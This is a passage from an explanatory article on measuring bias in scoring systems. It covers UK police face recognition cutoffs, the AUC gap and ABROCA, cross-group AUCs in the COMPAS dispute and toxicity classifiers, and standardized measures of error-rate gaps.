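The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads police lost, because a "potential match" can be the right person or a stranger. The selection rate formula roughly estimates the share of searches that return a result, using the TPIR and FPIR as the two rates and the share of suspects who are in the database as the base rate.

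Suppose the original cutoff was 0.8 and the laboratory's overall rates, a TPIR of 99.0% and an FPIR of 2.7%, applied to real searches. A yield of 56% would then mean that about 55% of suspects were in the database. Raising the cutoff to 0.9, where the TPIR was 91.9% and the FPIR was zero, would reduce the yield to about 51%, which is far above 14%.

The laboratory's rates don't apply to police work, for two likely reasons. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred still from a security camera will tend to score lower even against the right person, so a strict cutoff will reject many genuine matches. The police database is also over 100 times larger than the test database, so a low cutoff may return strangers far more often than it did in the test. The forces had a serious complaint if image quality accounts for most of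 the drop, but they mainly lost false leads if database size does.

Police could follow up a sample of searches that gave a result only at the lower cutoff and count how many led to the right person. The published figures don't include such a count, so the yield is a poor argument for either cutoff.

### Human review and its critics

The Home Office mainly defends the lower cutoff by saying that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and police are supposed to seek other evidence before acting. The Home Office says that these safeguards reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, and that police reissued their training and guidance after the test. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how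 many people police have questioned after a false match.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police time. The Guardian reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". The commissioners also objected that nobody had told the affected communities. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

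Human review could remove most false matches, but the laboratory's test didn't include it. Reviewing matches is also harder than it sounds, because the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect.

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the safeguards and find out whether the bias had affected people. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied on possible matches without enough other checks. Forces didn't always record their searches, and they had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Poor records make it hard to establish whom the bias affected, because a person could become a suspect without any note of why.

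The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter cutoff, which suggests that police were still using a lenient one, unless the pictures they submit have improved greatly or the two figures count matches differently.

### Two live systems

The laboratory has also tested systems that compare passers-by on a live camera feed with a watchlist. In 2023 it reported on NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. With a watchlist of about 178,000 photographs, the system produced no false positives at cutoffs of 0.64 or higher, and eight between 0.60 and 0.62, with no significant imbalance between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black people than Asian or white people had a false match, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met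 police use of facial recognition*. Tony Mansfield, the laboratory's principal research scientist, told MPs he believed police did not use such low cutoffs. ID Tech reported that the Metropolitan Police used the default of 0.6.

Eight false positives are too few to rule out a similar disparity at 0.6. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely identified were Black, and the same proportion of eight would be about five. Even if false matches were independent and equally likely in three groups of equal size, one particular group would account for five or more of the eight about 9% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not detect the disparity. Under its criteria, the laboratory nevertheless treats a system as equitable if the differences are not statistically significant.

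The laboratory used the same method for Corsight's Apollo 4, whose scores are on a different scale. It considered cutoffs of 50, 55 and 63, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 photographs. The summary on Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences in either error rate at 55 and 63, but doesn't include 50 in that finding.

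A cutoff that is safe for one system may not be safe for another. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, said it would set its cutoff at "0.6 or above" to get equitable false positive rates. A campaign group pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's system, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory warns that cutoffs for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

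### The replacement algorithm

With better software, police may eventually not have to choose between yield and equal treatment. The version tested, Cognitec's 5.5, was already old, and the company told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that its newer algorithms were more accurate and less biased. The Home Office instead bought a different algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026 and expected to start using that year. This appears to be the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of another laboratory test describes as intended for a new national face matching service.

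On 4 November 2026 the government also promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

In its summary of the Cognitec test, the Home Office wrote that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", while a spokesperson told reporters that it "has no statistically significant bias". Only the first description limits the claim to certain cutoffs. Cognitec's old software also came close to fitting that description, at least for false positives at 0.85, but police rejected a stricter cutoff after a month. Whether the replacement treats groups more equally in practice will depend on whether police get enough leads at its fair settings to keep using them.

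## Comparing the areas of the group curves

Researchers who compare many models usually reduce each group's ROC curve to the area under it, the AUC, and compare the groups' AUCs. A newer measure, ABROCA, uses the area between the two groups' curves instead.

### The AUC gap and ABROCA

The simplest comparison is a subtraction:

AUC gap = AUC_a − AUC_b

A positive gap means the score ranks people more accurately in group a. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), for example, uses the gap to compare skin cancer detection across subgroups of patients.

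The lender from the first section shows what this measure can hide. At a cutoff of 60, its two groups had the same error rates. Suppose that group b, with its 40 repayers and 60 defaulters, has the following results at the other two cutoffs:

| Cutoff | FPR, both groups | TPR, a | TPR, b | TPR gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 24/60 = 40% | 8/40 = 20% | 20 |
| 60 | 20% | 42/60 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% | 0 |
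| 40 | 45% | 54/60 = 90% | 38/40 = 95% | −5 |

Both AUCs are exactly 0.815, so the AUC gap is zero. But at a cutoff of 80, a repayer in group a is twice as likely to get a loan as a repayer in group b. The curves cross at an FPR of 20%, with group a's curve higher to the left of that point and group b's higher to the right. The area between the curves is 0.02 on each side, so the two areas cancel when the lender subtracts one AUC from the other.

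Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA to stop this cancelling. The name is short for Absolute Between-ROC Area:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_a(x) − ROC_b(x)| dx

Here x is a false positive rate, and ROC_a(x) is group a's true positive rate at x. For the lender, ABROCA is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. ABROCA is never smaller than the absolute AUC gap, and the two are equal if the curves don't cross.

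ABROCA is also the average difference between the groups' TPRs when the lender sets each group's cutoff to produce the same FPR, with all FPRs from 0 to 100% weighted equally. Here that average is 4 points. More than a quarter of it comes from FPRs above 50%, where the lender would be approving most of its defaulters. For FPRs from 0 to 20%, the average difference is 10 points.

Gardner and colleagues point out that users can restrict the range in this way by changing the limits of the integral. The paper's formula labels these limits as cutoffs, but they are false positive rates. A user who cares about cutoffs above 0.5 therefore has to find the false positive rates those cutoffs produce, which may differ between the groups.

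At least one software library uses the name ABROCA for the signed AUC gap. A negative result shows that a function computes the signed gap, because ABROCA can't be negative. If the result isn't negative, a user can test the function on the lender's 200 applicants, for whom ABROCA is 0.04 and the signed gap is zero.

### Equal false positive rates instead of equal cutoffs

Both measures are zero whenever the curves coincide, so neither detects the half-point shift, in which the groups' TPRs differ by up to 20 points at the same cutoff. ABROCA compares the groups at equal FPRs, and groups with shifted scores reach the same FPR at different cutoffs. In the lender's table, the two groups happen to have the same FPR at every cutoff, so the vertical distance between their curves equals the TPR gap applicants would experience.

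The areas are therefore most informative for an organisation that can set a separate cutoff for each group. If it has to use the same cutoff for everyone, the areas may not reveal its disparities at all. Gardner and colleagues seem not to have noticed this. They object to equalized odds partly because achieving it may require separate cutoffs, which many people reject as discriminatory, but their own measure usually compares the groups at separate cutoffs too.

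### A credit score with equal AUCs

Vogel and colleagues use a credit example to show how badly an AUC condition can fail at the cutoffs a bank would want. The bank scores applicants from 0 to 1. The scores of people who would not repay have the same distribution in both groups, but the scores of creditworthy people are distributed differently. Most creditworthy people in group a score above 0.8, and a few score very low. Those in group b all score at least 0.5, and their scores are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.

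The score meets a condition from earlier fairness research, which requires that a creditworthy person from either group have the same chance of scoring above a non-repayer drawn at random from the two groups combined. Non-repayers' scores have the same distribution in each group, so the AUCs computed within each group are also equal.

At a cutoff of 0.85, the bank refuses 30% of group a's creditworthy applicants and 60% of group b's. The two rates are equal only at a cutoff of 0.72, where both are 20%. But at that cutoff the bank lends to about 25% of the applicants who won't repay, and Vogel and colleagues doubt that a bank could sustain this.

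Below 0.72, the advantage switches to group b, because the creditworthy people with very low scores are all in group a. This advantage offsets group b's disadvantage at strict cutoffs in the AUCs. But it doesn't help group b's applicants if the bank never lends at such lenient cutoffs.

### Why equal AUCs guarantee so little

Let D(x) be the height of group a's curve above group b's at a false positive rate of x:

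D(x) = ROC_a(x) − ROC_b(x)

The AUC gap is the integral of D(x) from 0 to 1. If D(x) were positive everywhere between the corners, the integral would be positive, and if D(x) were negative everywhere, the integral would be negative. So if the AUC gap is zero and the curves are continuous, D(x) must be zero at least once between the corners, which means the curves meet there. Equal AUCs don't determine where the curves meet or how far apart they are elsewhere.

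The condition in the credit example guarantees slightly more. Vogel and colleagues prove that under this condition, the groups must have equal TPRs at some cutoff, which is 0.72 in their example. This is because both groups are measured against the same pool of non-repayers, so any given FPR corresponds to one cutoff. The groups' own curves don't guarantee equal TPRs at a shared cutoff, because each group may reach the point where the curves meet at a different cutoff, as happens with the half-point shift.

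Unequal AUCs don't prove that a lender's decisions violate equalized odds. In the earlier example of two groups with unequal spread, the AUCs are 0.76 and 0.67, but both groups have the same error rates at a cutoff of 1. Vogel and colleagues conclude that a fair score must satisfy conditions at particular points on the curves, and they train scores to do so.

### The first ABROCA study

Gardner and colleagues developed ABROCA to assess predictions of which students would drop out of online courses. A university might use one dropout score for several kinds of help, each with its own cutoff, so they looked for a measure that did not depend on a single cutoff.

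The researchers rebuilt five models from two earlier studies and applied them to 44 courses with over four million learners. Each model used three weeks of activity to predict whether a learner would still be active in the final week. They trained each model on earlier runs of a course, tested it on the latest run, and compared the ROC curves for men and women. They inferred gender from names and left out learners with ambiguous names.

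| Model | Mean ABROCA | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.035 | 0.653 |
| Support vector machine | 0.031 | 0.693 |
| Classification tree | 0.028 | 0.715 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.018 | 0.558 |

The classification tree was the most accurate model and had the second-lowest ABROCA, so Gardner and colleagues found no strict trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA, but it was barely better than guessing. A useless score has an ABROCA of zero because both groups' curves lie on the diagonal, so ABROCA has to be read alongside the AUCs.

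Two details of the paper could mislead readers. In one business course, the neural network's curves for men and women crossed at four points. Gardner and colleagues describe these as cutoffs that achieve equalized odds, but that is true only if men and women reach each point at the same cutoff. Gardner and colleagues also give ABROCA's practical range as 0.5 to 1, which is the usual range of an AUC, but the area between two curves above the diagonal can't exceed 0.5.

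Courses with a very high proportion of men, or with fewer than about 45% men, tended to have a higher ABROCA. The models may have been less fair in those courses, but the courses also had fewer people in one group, and later research showed that this imbalance raises ABROCA by chance.

### Above zero by chance

Even if a score works identically for two groups, their curves will differ slightly in any sample. The AUC gap will be positive in some samples and negative in others, averaging about zero. ABROCA counts every difference as positive, so its average is above zero.

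Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, used simulations to find out how far above zero it would be. They created two equally large groups with the same true ROC curve and an AUC of 0.8, and made half of the cases positive. They trained a logistic regression model on 80% of the data and calculated ABROCA on the remaining 20%. After 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, the medians were:

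| Test cases, both groups together | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

These medians shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. At that rate, it would take about 6,000 to 9,000 test cases to bring the median down to 0.01. The distribution is also skewed, so some samples give much higher values than the median. With 100 test cases, the middle 95% of results started at 0.03, and a researcher who treated that range as a confidence interval would conclude that a perfectly fair model was biased.

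By this standard, the lender's ABROCA of 0.04 is unremarkable, because with 200 applicants chance alone would typically produce a value between 0.04 and 0.08. Yet the 20-point TPR gap at a cutoff of 80 would just reach statistical significance in an ordinary test of two proportions (p = 0.04), provided that the lender had chosen that cutoff in advance. Because ABROCA averages the gap between the curves over every FPR, it can hide a difference that is detectable at the cutoff in use.

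Small groups and rare outcomes make the problem worse. In another set of simulations, Borchers and Baker put 90% of people in one group, gave 90% of people the same outcome, or did both. (The text gives the total sample as 3,000, but a figure caption gives 5,000.) Either imbalance made ABROCA higher by chance and more variable, and the two together had the largest effect. If a test set has 1,000 people, a 10% minority and a 10% base rate, the minority group has only about ten positives, so each one moves the group's TPR by about 10 percentage points.

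When the true AUCs differed, ABROCA approached the AUC gap as the sample grew, such as 0.2 for true AUCs of 0.8 and 0.6. This is expected when the curves don't cross, because the two measures are then equal. ABROCA adds information only when the curves cross. Borchers and Baker call it a conundrum that chance inflates ABROCA most when the AUCs are close, which is also when researchers need it to find differences that the AUC gap would miss.

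The AUC gap is noisy too. By a standard formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.045 in a group with 50 positives and 50 negatives, and about 0.087 in a group with 10 positives and 90 negatives. The 95% margin of error for the gap between two groups with the same makeup is about 0.12 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. However, the errors go in both directions, and statisticians have well-established tests for the gap.

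*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* uses one of these, DeLong's test, which estimates the variance of an AUC from how the positives rank against the negatives. The test has one version for two curves from the same data and another for curves from different data. The different-data version is normally the right one for an AUC gap between two groups of patients, because the groups contain different people. The paper reports using the same-data version for its group comparisons.

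### A test that shuffles the groups

ABROCA had no established significance test until Borchers (2025) proposed one in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. He first checked whether ABROCA follows a standard distribution when there is no true difference, which would have allowed a simple formula. The normal, t and F distributions did not fit. A Weibull distribution, which can be skewed, came closest but did not fit in the tails, where accuracy matters most for a significance test.

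His solution is a randomization test:

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random, leaving everyone's score and outcome unchanged.
3. Calculate ABROCA for the shuffled groups, and repeat many times.
4. Take the share of shuffles with a higher ABROCA than the real one as the p-value.

Shuffling breaks any link between group and score, so the shuffled values show what chance alone would produce. Their average is above zero, as it is for any ABROCA, and the test accounts for this automatically.

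Shuffling the group labels across everyone can be misleading if the groups have very different base rates. Suppose 450 of the 900 people in group a are positives, but only 5 of the 100 in group b. After shuffling, group b will have about 45 positives, and its curve will be much less noisy than the real one. The real ABROCA could then look significant just because group b's real curve is based on only five positives. To avoid this, an auditor can shuffle the group labels separately among positives and among negatives, which keeps the number of each in every group the same.

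Borchers also used simulations to estimate the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With 1,000 test cases split evenly across groups and outcomes, the test reached that level only if the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, its power was well below 80% even with 2,000 cases.

The test had even less power with imbalanced data. Borchers set the true AUCs to 0.8 and 0.7 and split the groups, the outcomes or both 90/10. Power remained low in all three cases, even with 2,000 test cases. If both are split 90/10 and the outcome of interest is the rare one, only about 20 of the 2,000 cases are positives from the smaller group. Borchers reports that test sets in studies of higher education rarely exceed 2,000 cases, and suggests pooling data from several institutions. Without pooling, a non-significant ABROCA for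 a small minority is very weak evidence that a model treats the group fairly.

These power figures are all for groups with different AUCs. Borchers did not simulate groups like the lender's, whose curves cross and have equal areas, so the test's power is still unknown in the situation ABROCA was designed for.

Some researchers have started to account for chance. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) audits knowledge-tracing models, which use a student's past answers to predict whether the next one will be correct. The audit compares the largest group with every other group that has at least 20 students and 200 test answers. It reports a 95% interval for each ABROCA, based on 200 random resamples of students, and a p-value based on 200 shuffles of the group labels.

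The audit uses only p-values to claim that a single ABROCA is significant. ABROCA can't be negative, so resampling produces values above zero even for a fair model, and an interval that excludes zero doesn't show that the model is unfair. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The audit also reports each group's AUC and the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps at a cutoff of 0.5.

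### The dispute over the misuse of AUC

American government agencies have used AUCs to defend scores that affect people's liberty and families. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) object to this practice in *The Misuse of AUC* on several grounds, including that equal AUCs do not show that a score treats racial groups fairly.

Their main example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether people in federal prisons will be rearrested or return to custody after release. The tool sorts them into four risk levels, which affect their access to programmes and chance of earning earlier release. In 2020, a department report called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool, as evidenced by the nearly equal scores" for AUC across racial groups.

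That conclusion doesn't follow, because groups with nearly equal AUCs can have very different shares of people wrongly placed in the high-risk level, as the lender's table and the half-point shift both show. The department has since changed the cutoffs between risk levels, partly to reduce racial and ethnic disparities in the earlier groupings. The AUCs did not reveal those disparities, which depended on where the cutoffs were.

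The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Its developers found an AUC of 0.77 for non-Black children and 0.74 for Black children, and wrote that the tool was slightly better at predicting outcomes for non-Black children. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn that such comparisons may mislead. The developers' conclusion is reasonable as a statement about ranking within each group, but it does not mean that families in the two groups face similar error rates.

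In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), Baker, Bosch and colleagues responded that AUC is not the problem. They accept that agencies often use AUC carelessly, but argue that most of the criticisms would apply to any measure used alone. Ryan Baker, the lead author, also co-wrote the paper that introduced ABROCA and the simulation study that warned about it.

Much of the argument is about accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give an example in which two classifiers each rank five positives and five negatives. When the top five people are classified as positive, the first classifier, with an AUC of 0.84, gets six of the ten decisions right, while the second, with an AUC of 0.64, gets eight right. Baker and colleagues reply that accuracy is a poor standard for judging AUC, because it gives both kinds of error equal weight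 and can be high for a useless model if one outcome is rare.

They are right about accuracy, but the example still matters for fairness if we treat the two classifiers as two groups with the same cutoff. The group with an AUC of 0.84 then has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, while the group with an AUC of 0.64 has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. An auditor who compared only the AUCs would think the first group was better served, even though its false positive and false negative rates are both twice as high. This holds whether or not accuracy is a good measure.

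The two sides also disagree about rare outcomes. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call AUC a noisy measure when few people have the outcome. Baker and colleagues agree that its confidence intervals widen, but say that it still works better than accuracy and several other common measures. A difference in base rates between groups doesn't by itself create an AUC gap, but if a group has few positives, its AUC may be too uncertain for a useful comparison.

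Accuracy on a fixed test set is a proportion, and textbooks give formulas for its confidence interval. Baker and colleagues' claim that accuracy has no closed-form interval is therefore wrong in this case. TPRs and FPRs are proportions too, so an auditor can easily put intervals around them at the cutoff in use.

Baker and colleagues concede that choosing a model by its AUC does little to prevent it from working well for one group and badly for another, but they add that the same is true of every common performance measure that ignores differences between groups. This is a fair defence of using AUC to choose models. It doesn't justify an agency's claim that equal group AUCs prove neutrality, because the agency could have compared the groups' error rates at its own cutoffs.

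The developer of Wisconsin's system for predicting which students will drop out of school used AUC to choose the model. Journalists later found that the system's false positive rate was much higher for Black and Latino students than for white students. Baker and colleagues see no reason to blame AUC for the system's problems. AUC didn't cause the disparity, but finding it required comparing the groups' false positive rates.

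The reply makes two arguments for measures based on area. First, a partial AUC, which covers only a chosen part of the curve, can focus on the decisions that matter. Second, real data shift over time, so performance near the current cutoff is worth knowing as well as performance at it. For the lender, restricting the comparison to FPRs of up to 20% reveals group a's advantage. It would not reveal a half-point shift, because curves that coincide also have equal partial areas.

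The other argument is that organisations often try to reduce bias by setting a separate cutoff for each group after training, so they need a model that performs well over a range of cutoffs. Baker and colleagues mention ABROCA as a fairness measure for this purpose. The argument is sound if separate cutoffs are allowed, because an organisation can correct a shift by moving one group's cutoff but can't raise a curve that is too low. An American lender that may not set cutoffs by race can't make this correction, so its applicants would bear the full effect of a shift even though the AUC gap and ABROCA are both zero.

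## Comparisons across groups that keep the common cutoff

When a lender uses one cutoff for everyone, applicants from both groups compete on the same scale. The chance that an applicant who would repay gets a loan then depends partly on how their group's scores compare with the other group's. Neither group's own ROC curve shows this comparison, so Kallus and Zhou plot the TPR of one group against the FPR of the other.

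### The cross-ROC curve

At cutoff t, the cross-ROC curve for group a's positives and group b's negatives has the point

(FPR_b(t), TPR_a(t))

A second curve swaps the groups. The area under each curve is a cross-group AUC, or xAUC:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a random positive from group a scores above a random negative from group b)

In the half-point shift, where all of group b's scores are half a point lower, the two cross-ROC curves have the points (0.07, 0.69) and (0.16, 0.50) at a cutoff of 1, so they are clearly apart even though the groups' own curves coincide. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, each area depends only on the difference between two means, divided by √2:

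| Positive from | Negative from | Difference in means | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| b | b | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| a | b | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| b | a | 1.0 | 0.76 |

A defaulter from group a outscores a repayer from group b in 24% of such pairs. The opposite mistake, in which a defaulter from group b outscores a repayer from group a, occurs in only 8%. The AUC gap and ABROCA are both zero here.

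The AUC for the whole dataset is a weighted average of these four numbers, so the high cross-group AUC can largely offset the low one.

Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in a heart disease risk model that used data from the Framingham study. The AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. But in random pairs, a man who developed heart disease outscored a woman who didn't 79.5% of the time, while a woman who developed it outscored a man who didn't 73.7% of the time. A hospital that used this score to ration preventive care would more often pass over women who needed it.

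### ProPublica, Northpointe and COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats everyone scoring above 4 as higher risk. With Y = 1 for reoffending within two years, the results for 7,214 defendants included these:

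| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those flagged who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be in the higher-risk class. When ProPublica raised the cutoff to 7, they were three times as likely.

In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, reanalysed the data and rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that the tool had "accuracy equity", meaning similar AUCs within each group, and "predictive parity", meaning that similar shares of the people flagged in each group went on to reoffend. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the tool's customers, mainly judges, but that things looked very different to defendants the tool had wrongly classified.

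The two sides hardly disagreed about how well the tool ranked defendants. ProPublica's own concordance score, a relative of the AUC that accounts for when people reoffend, was 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. The two sides disagreed about whether this similar accuracy made the tool fair.

ProPublica's published counts are enough for a rough cross-group comparison. If "low" and "higher risk" are the only two scores and ties count as half, the AUC is 0.64 within each group. Comparing Black reoffenders with white non-reoffenders gives 0.74, while comparing white reoffenders with Black non-reoffenders gives 0.54, barely better than chance. This last figure is so low because COMPAS flagged 52% of white reoffenders and 45% of Black people who did not reoffend. The same scores therefore have equal AUCs within each group but very unequal false positive rates between groups.

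Kallus and Zhou examined the question in more detail. They trained their own logistic regression model on the court records, because COMPAS's ten scores were too coarse for their purpose. They code not reoffending as Y = 1, so a higher score means a safer person. Their results were:

| Pair | Chance that the model ranks the non-reoffender as safer |
|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender, Black reoffender | 0.737 |
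| White non-reoffender, white reoffender | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender, white reoffender | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender, Black reoffender | 0.813 |

Judged by the first two rows, the model works slightly better for Black defendants. But it ranked a white reoffender as safer than a Black non-reoffender in about 40% of such pairs, and a Black reoffender as safer than a white non-reoffender in about 19%. The two cross-group figures have standard errors of around 0.02, so chance can't explain the difference. For a second type of model, the cross-group figures were 0.599 and 0.827.

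Comparing each group with people of both races helps to show who benefits from the model's errors. The model correctly ranked a random Black reoffender as riskier than a random non-reoffender of either race 77% of the time, but a random white reoffender only 64% of the time. The gap was smaller for non-reoffenders, who were correctly ranked below a random reoffender of either race 70% of the time if Black and 78% if white. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the disparity comes mostly from the model underrating the risk of white reoffenders.

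This undermines Northpointe's use of equal AUCs as evidence of fairness, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute. The model was also well calibrated within each group, and a calibrated score can easily have a cross-group gap if base rates differ, as the half-point shift does when the base rates are 60% and 41%. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling the gap wrong relies on the moral assumption that random members of each set should face similar risks of misranking, however common reoffending is in their group.

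*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which suggests that the cross-group comparison would still hold if the data were corrected.

### BPSN and BNSP in toxicity scores

Software that scores online comments for toxicity has a similar problem with comments that mention certain identities. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text*, compare comments that mention an identity (the subgroup) with all other comments (the background). Y = 1 means that a comment is toxic. They use three AUCs:

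- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity.
- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic comments that don't mention the identity with harmless ones that do. A low value points to false positives in the subgroup.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless comments that don't mention the identity with toxic ones that do. A low value points to false negatives in the subgroup.

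If group b is the subgroup and group a the background, BPSN is xAUC(a, b) and BNSP is xAUC(b, a). However, Vogel and colleagues use the same names for versions that compare one group with both groups combined, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective, a publicly available toxicity classifier, on about 77,000 artificial sentences. The later version was trained with a method for reducing bias.

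| Word in the sentence | Version | Subgroup AUC | BPSN | BNSP | Average equality gap, harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 1 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| homosexual | 6 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| gay | 1 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| gay | 6 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.47 |

Version 1 separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly among those containing "homosexual". But it scored a harmless sentence with that word higher than a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time. Version 6 did so only 9% of the time.

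The average equality gap compares sentences with the same outcome. For harmless sentences, it is the chance that one with the word scores higher than one without it, minus 0.5, so zero means that neither set tends to score higher. The gap barely changed between versions. In version 6, a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than a harmless one without it about 97% of the time. The scores of these sentences had fallen below those of most toxic sentences, but not to the level of other harmless ones, so a website with a low cutoff could still flag them far more often than other harmless sentences.

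*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) also notes that the average equality gap can reveal score shifts too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones.

On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to short ones, where the developers had added most of the new training data. About 28% of the real comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. These measures, like an ordinary AUC, don't depend on such differences in base rates.

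### ROC curves between people with the same outcome

The plots described earlier, of one group's TPR or FPR against the other's, are also ROC curves. The TPR plot compares the two groups' positives, and the FPR plot compares their negatives. Together they test fairness directly, because a score satisfies equalized odds at every common cutoff exactly when both curves lie on the diagonal. Each curve's largest vertical distance from the diagonal is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, also called the Kolmogorov distance.

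Vogel and colleagues show how much an auditor can learn from checking only some points on one of these curves. Suppose the density of scores stays between m and M in every set, the gap is at most ε at each point checked, and neighbouring points are at most d apart on the horizontal axis. Between those points,

gap ≤ ε + (M + m)/(2m) × d

If M is four times m, a gap missed by points 0.02 apart can exceed ε by at most 5 percentage points. The guarantee is weak when scores are common in one part of the scale and very rare in another, because M is then many times m.

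### Averaging the gap over cutoffs

The largest gap may occur at a cutoff that nobody uses, so an auditor may also want an average. For a score with a limited range, the average absolute TPR gap over all cutoffs is

average gap = W / (length of the score range)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least that one group's positives would have to move, on average, to match the other's. The same formula works for negatives and FPRs. In the half-point shift, W is 0.5. On a scale from −4.5 to 5.5, which covers nearly everyone, the average gap is 5 percentage points. If the lender widened the scale to 20 points by adding scores that nobody gets, the average would fall to 2.5.

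Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, warn of a subtler version of this trick. An organisation could stretch the parts of its scale where the gap is small and squeeze the parts where it is large. Nobody's rank would change, but the average gap would shrink. Their standardized measure gives each cutoff a weight equal to the share of people with that score:

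standardized TPR gap = average of |TPR_a(t) − TPR_b(t)|, where t is the score of a random person

This depends only on people's ranks, so stretching the scale doesn't change it. If the groups in the half-point shift are the same size and half of each group is positive, the standardized gap is 10.9 points for both the TPR and the FPR.

Becker and colleagues also applied the measure to COMPAS's own scores:

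| Measure, Black and white defendants | Value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized TPR gap | 0.161 | below 0.01 |
| Standardized FPR gap | 0.154 | below 0.01 |
| ABROCA | 0.016 | 0.31 |
| Area between the two cross-ROC curves | 0.273 | below 0.01 |

The groups' own ROC curves are nearly the same, but their error rates differ by about 16 points at a typical cutoff. The TPR and FPR gaps all disadvantage Black defendants, so the disparity that ProPublica reported was not peculiar to its cutoff of 4. It looks very much like a shift in scores between the groups.

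(Both Becker and colleagues and Kallus and Zhou describe the outcome as violent reoffending. Their sample sizes, 7,214 and 6,167, instead match or nearly match ProPublica's samples for reoffending of any kind.)

In another experiment, a logistic regression model predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000. Women had lower true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR) than men at every common cutoff, even though their ROC curve was above men's almost everywhere, which might suggest that the model favored them. Which gap was larger depended on how the cutoffs were weighted. The average gap was 16.1 points in TPR and 11.8 in FPR when the whole scale was weighted evenly, but 10.7 and 16.4 when it was weighted by where people scored.

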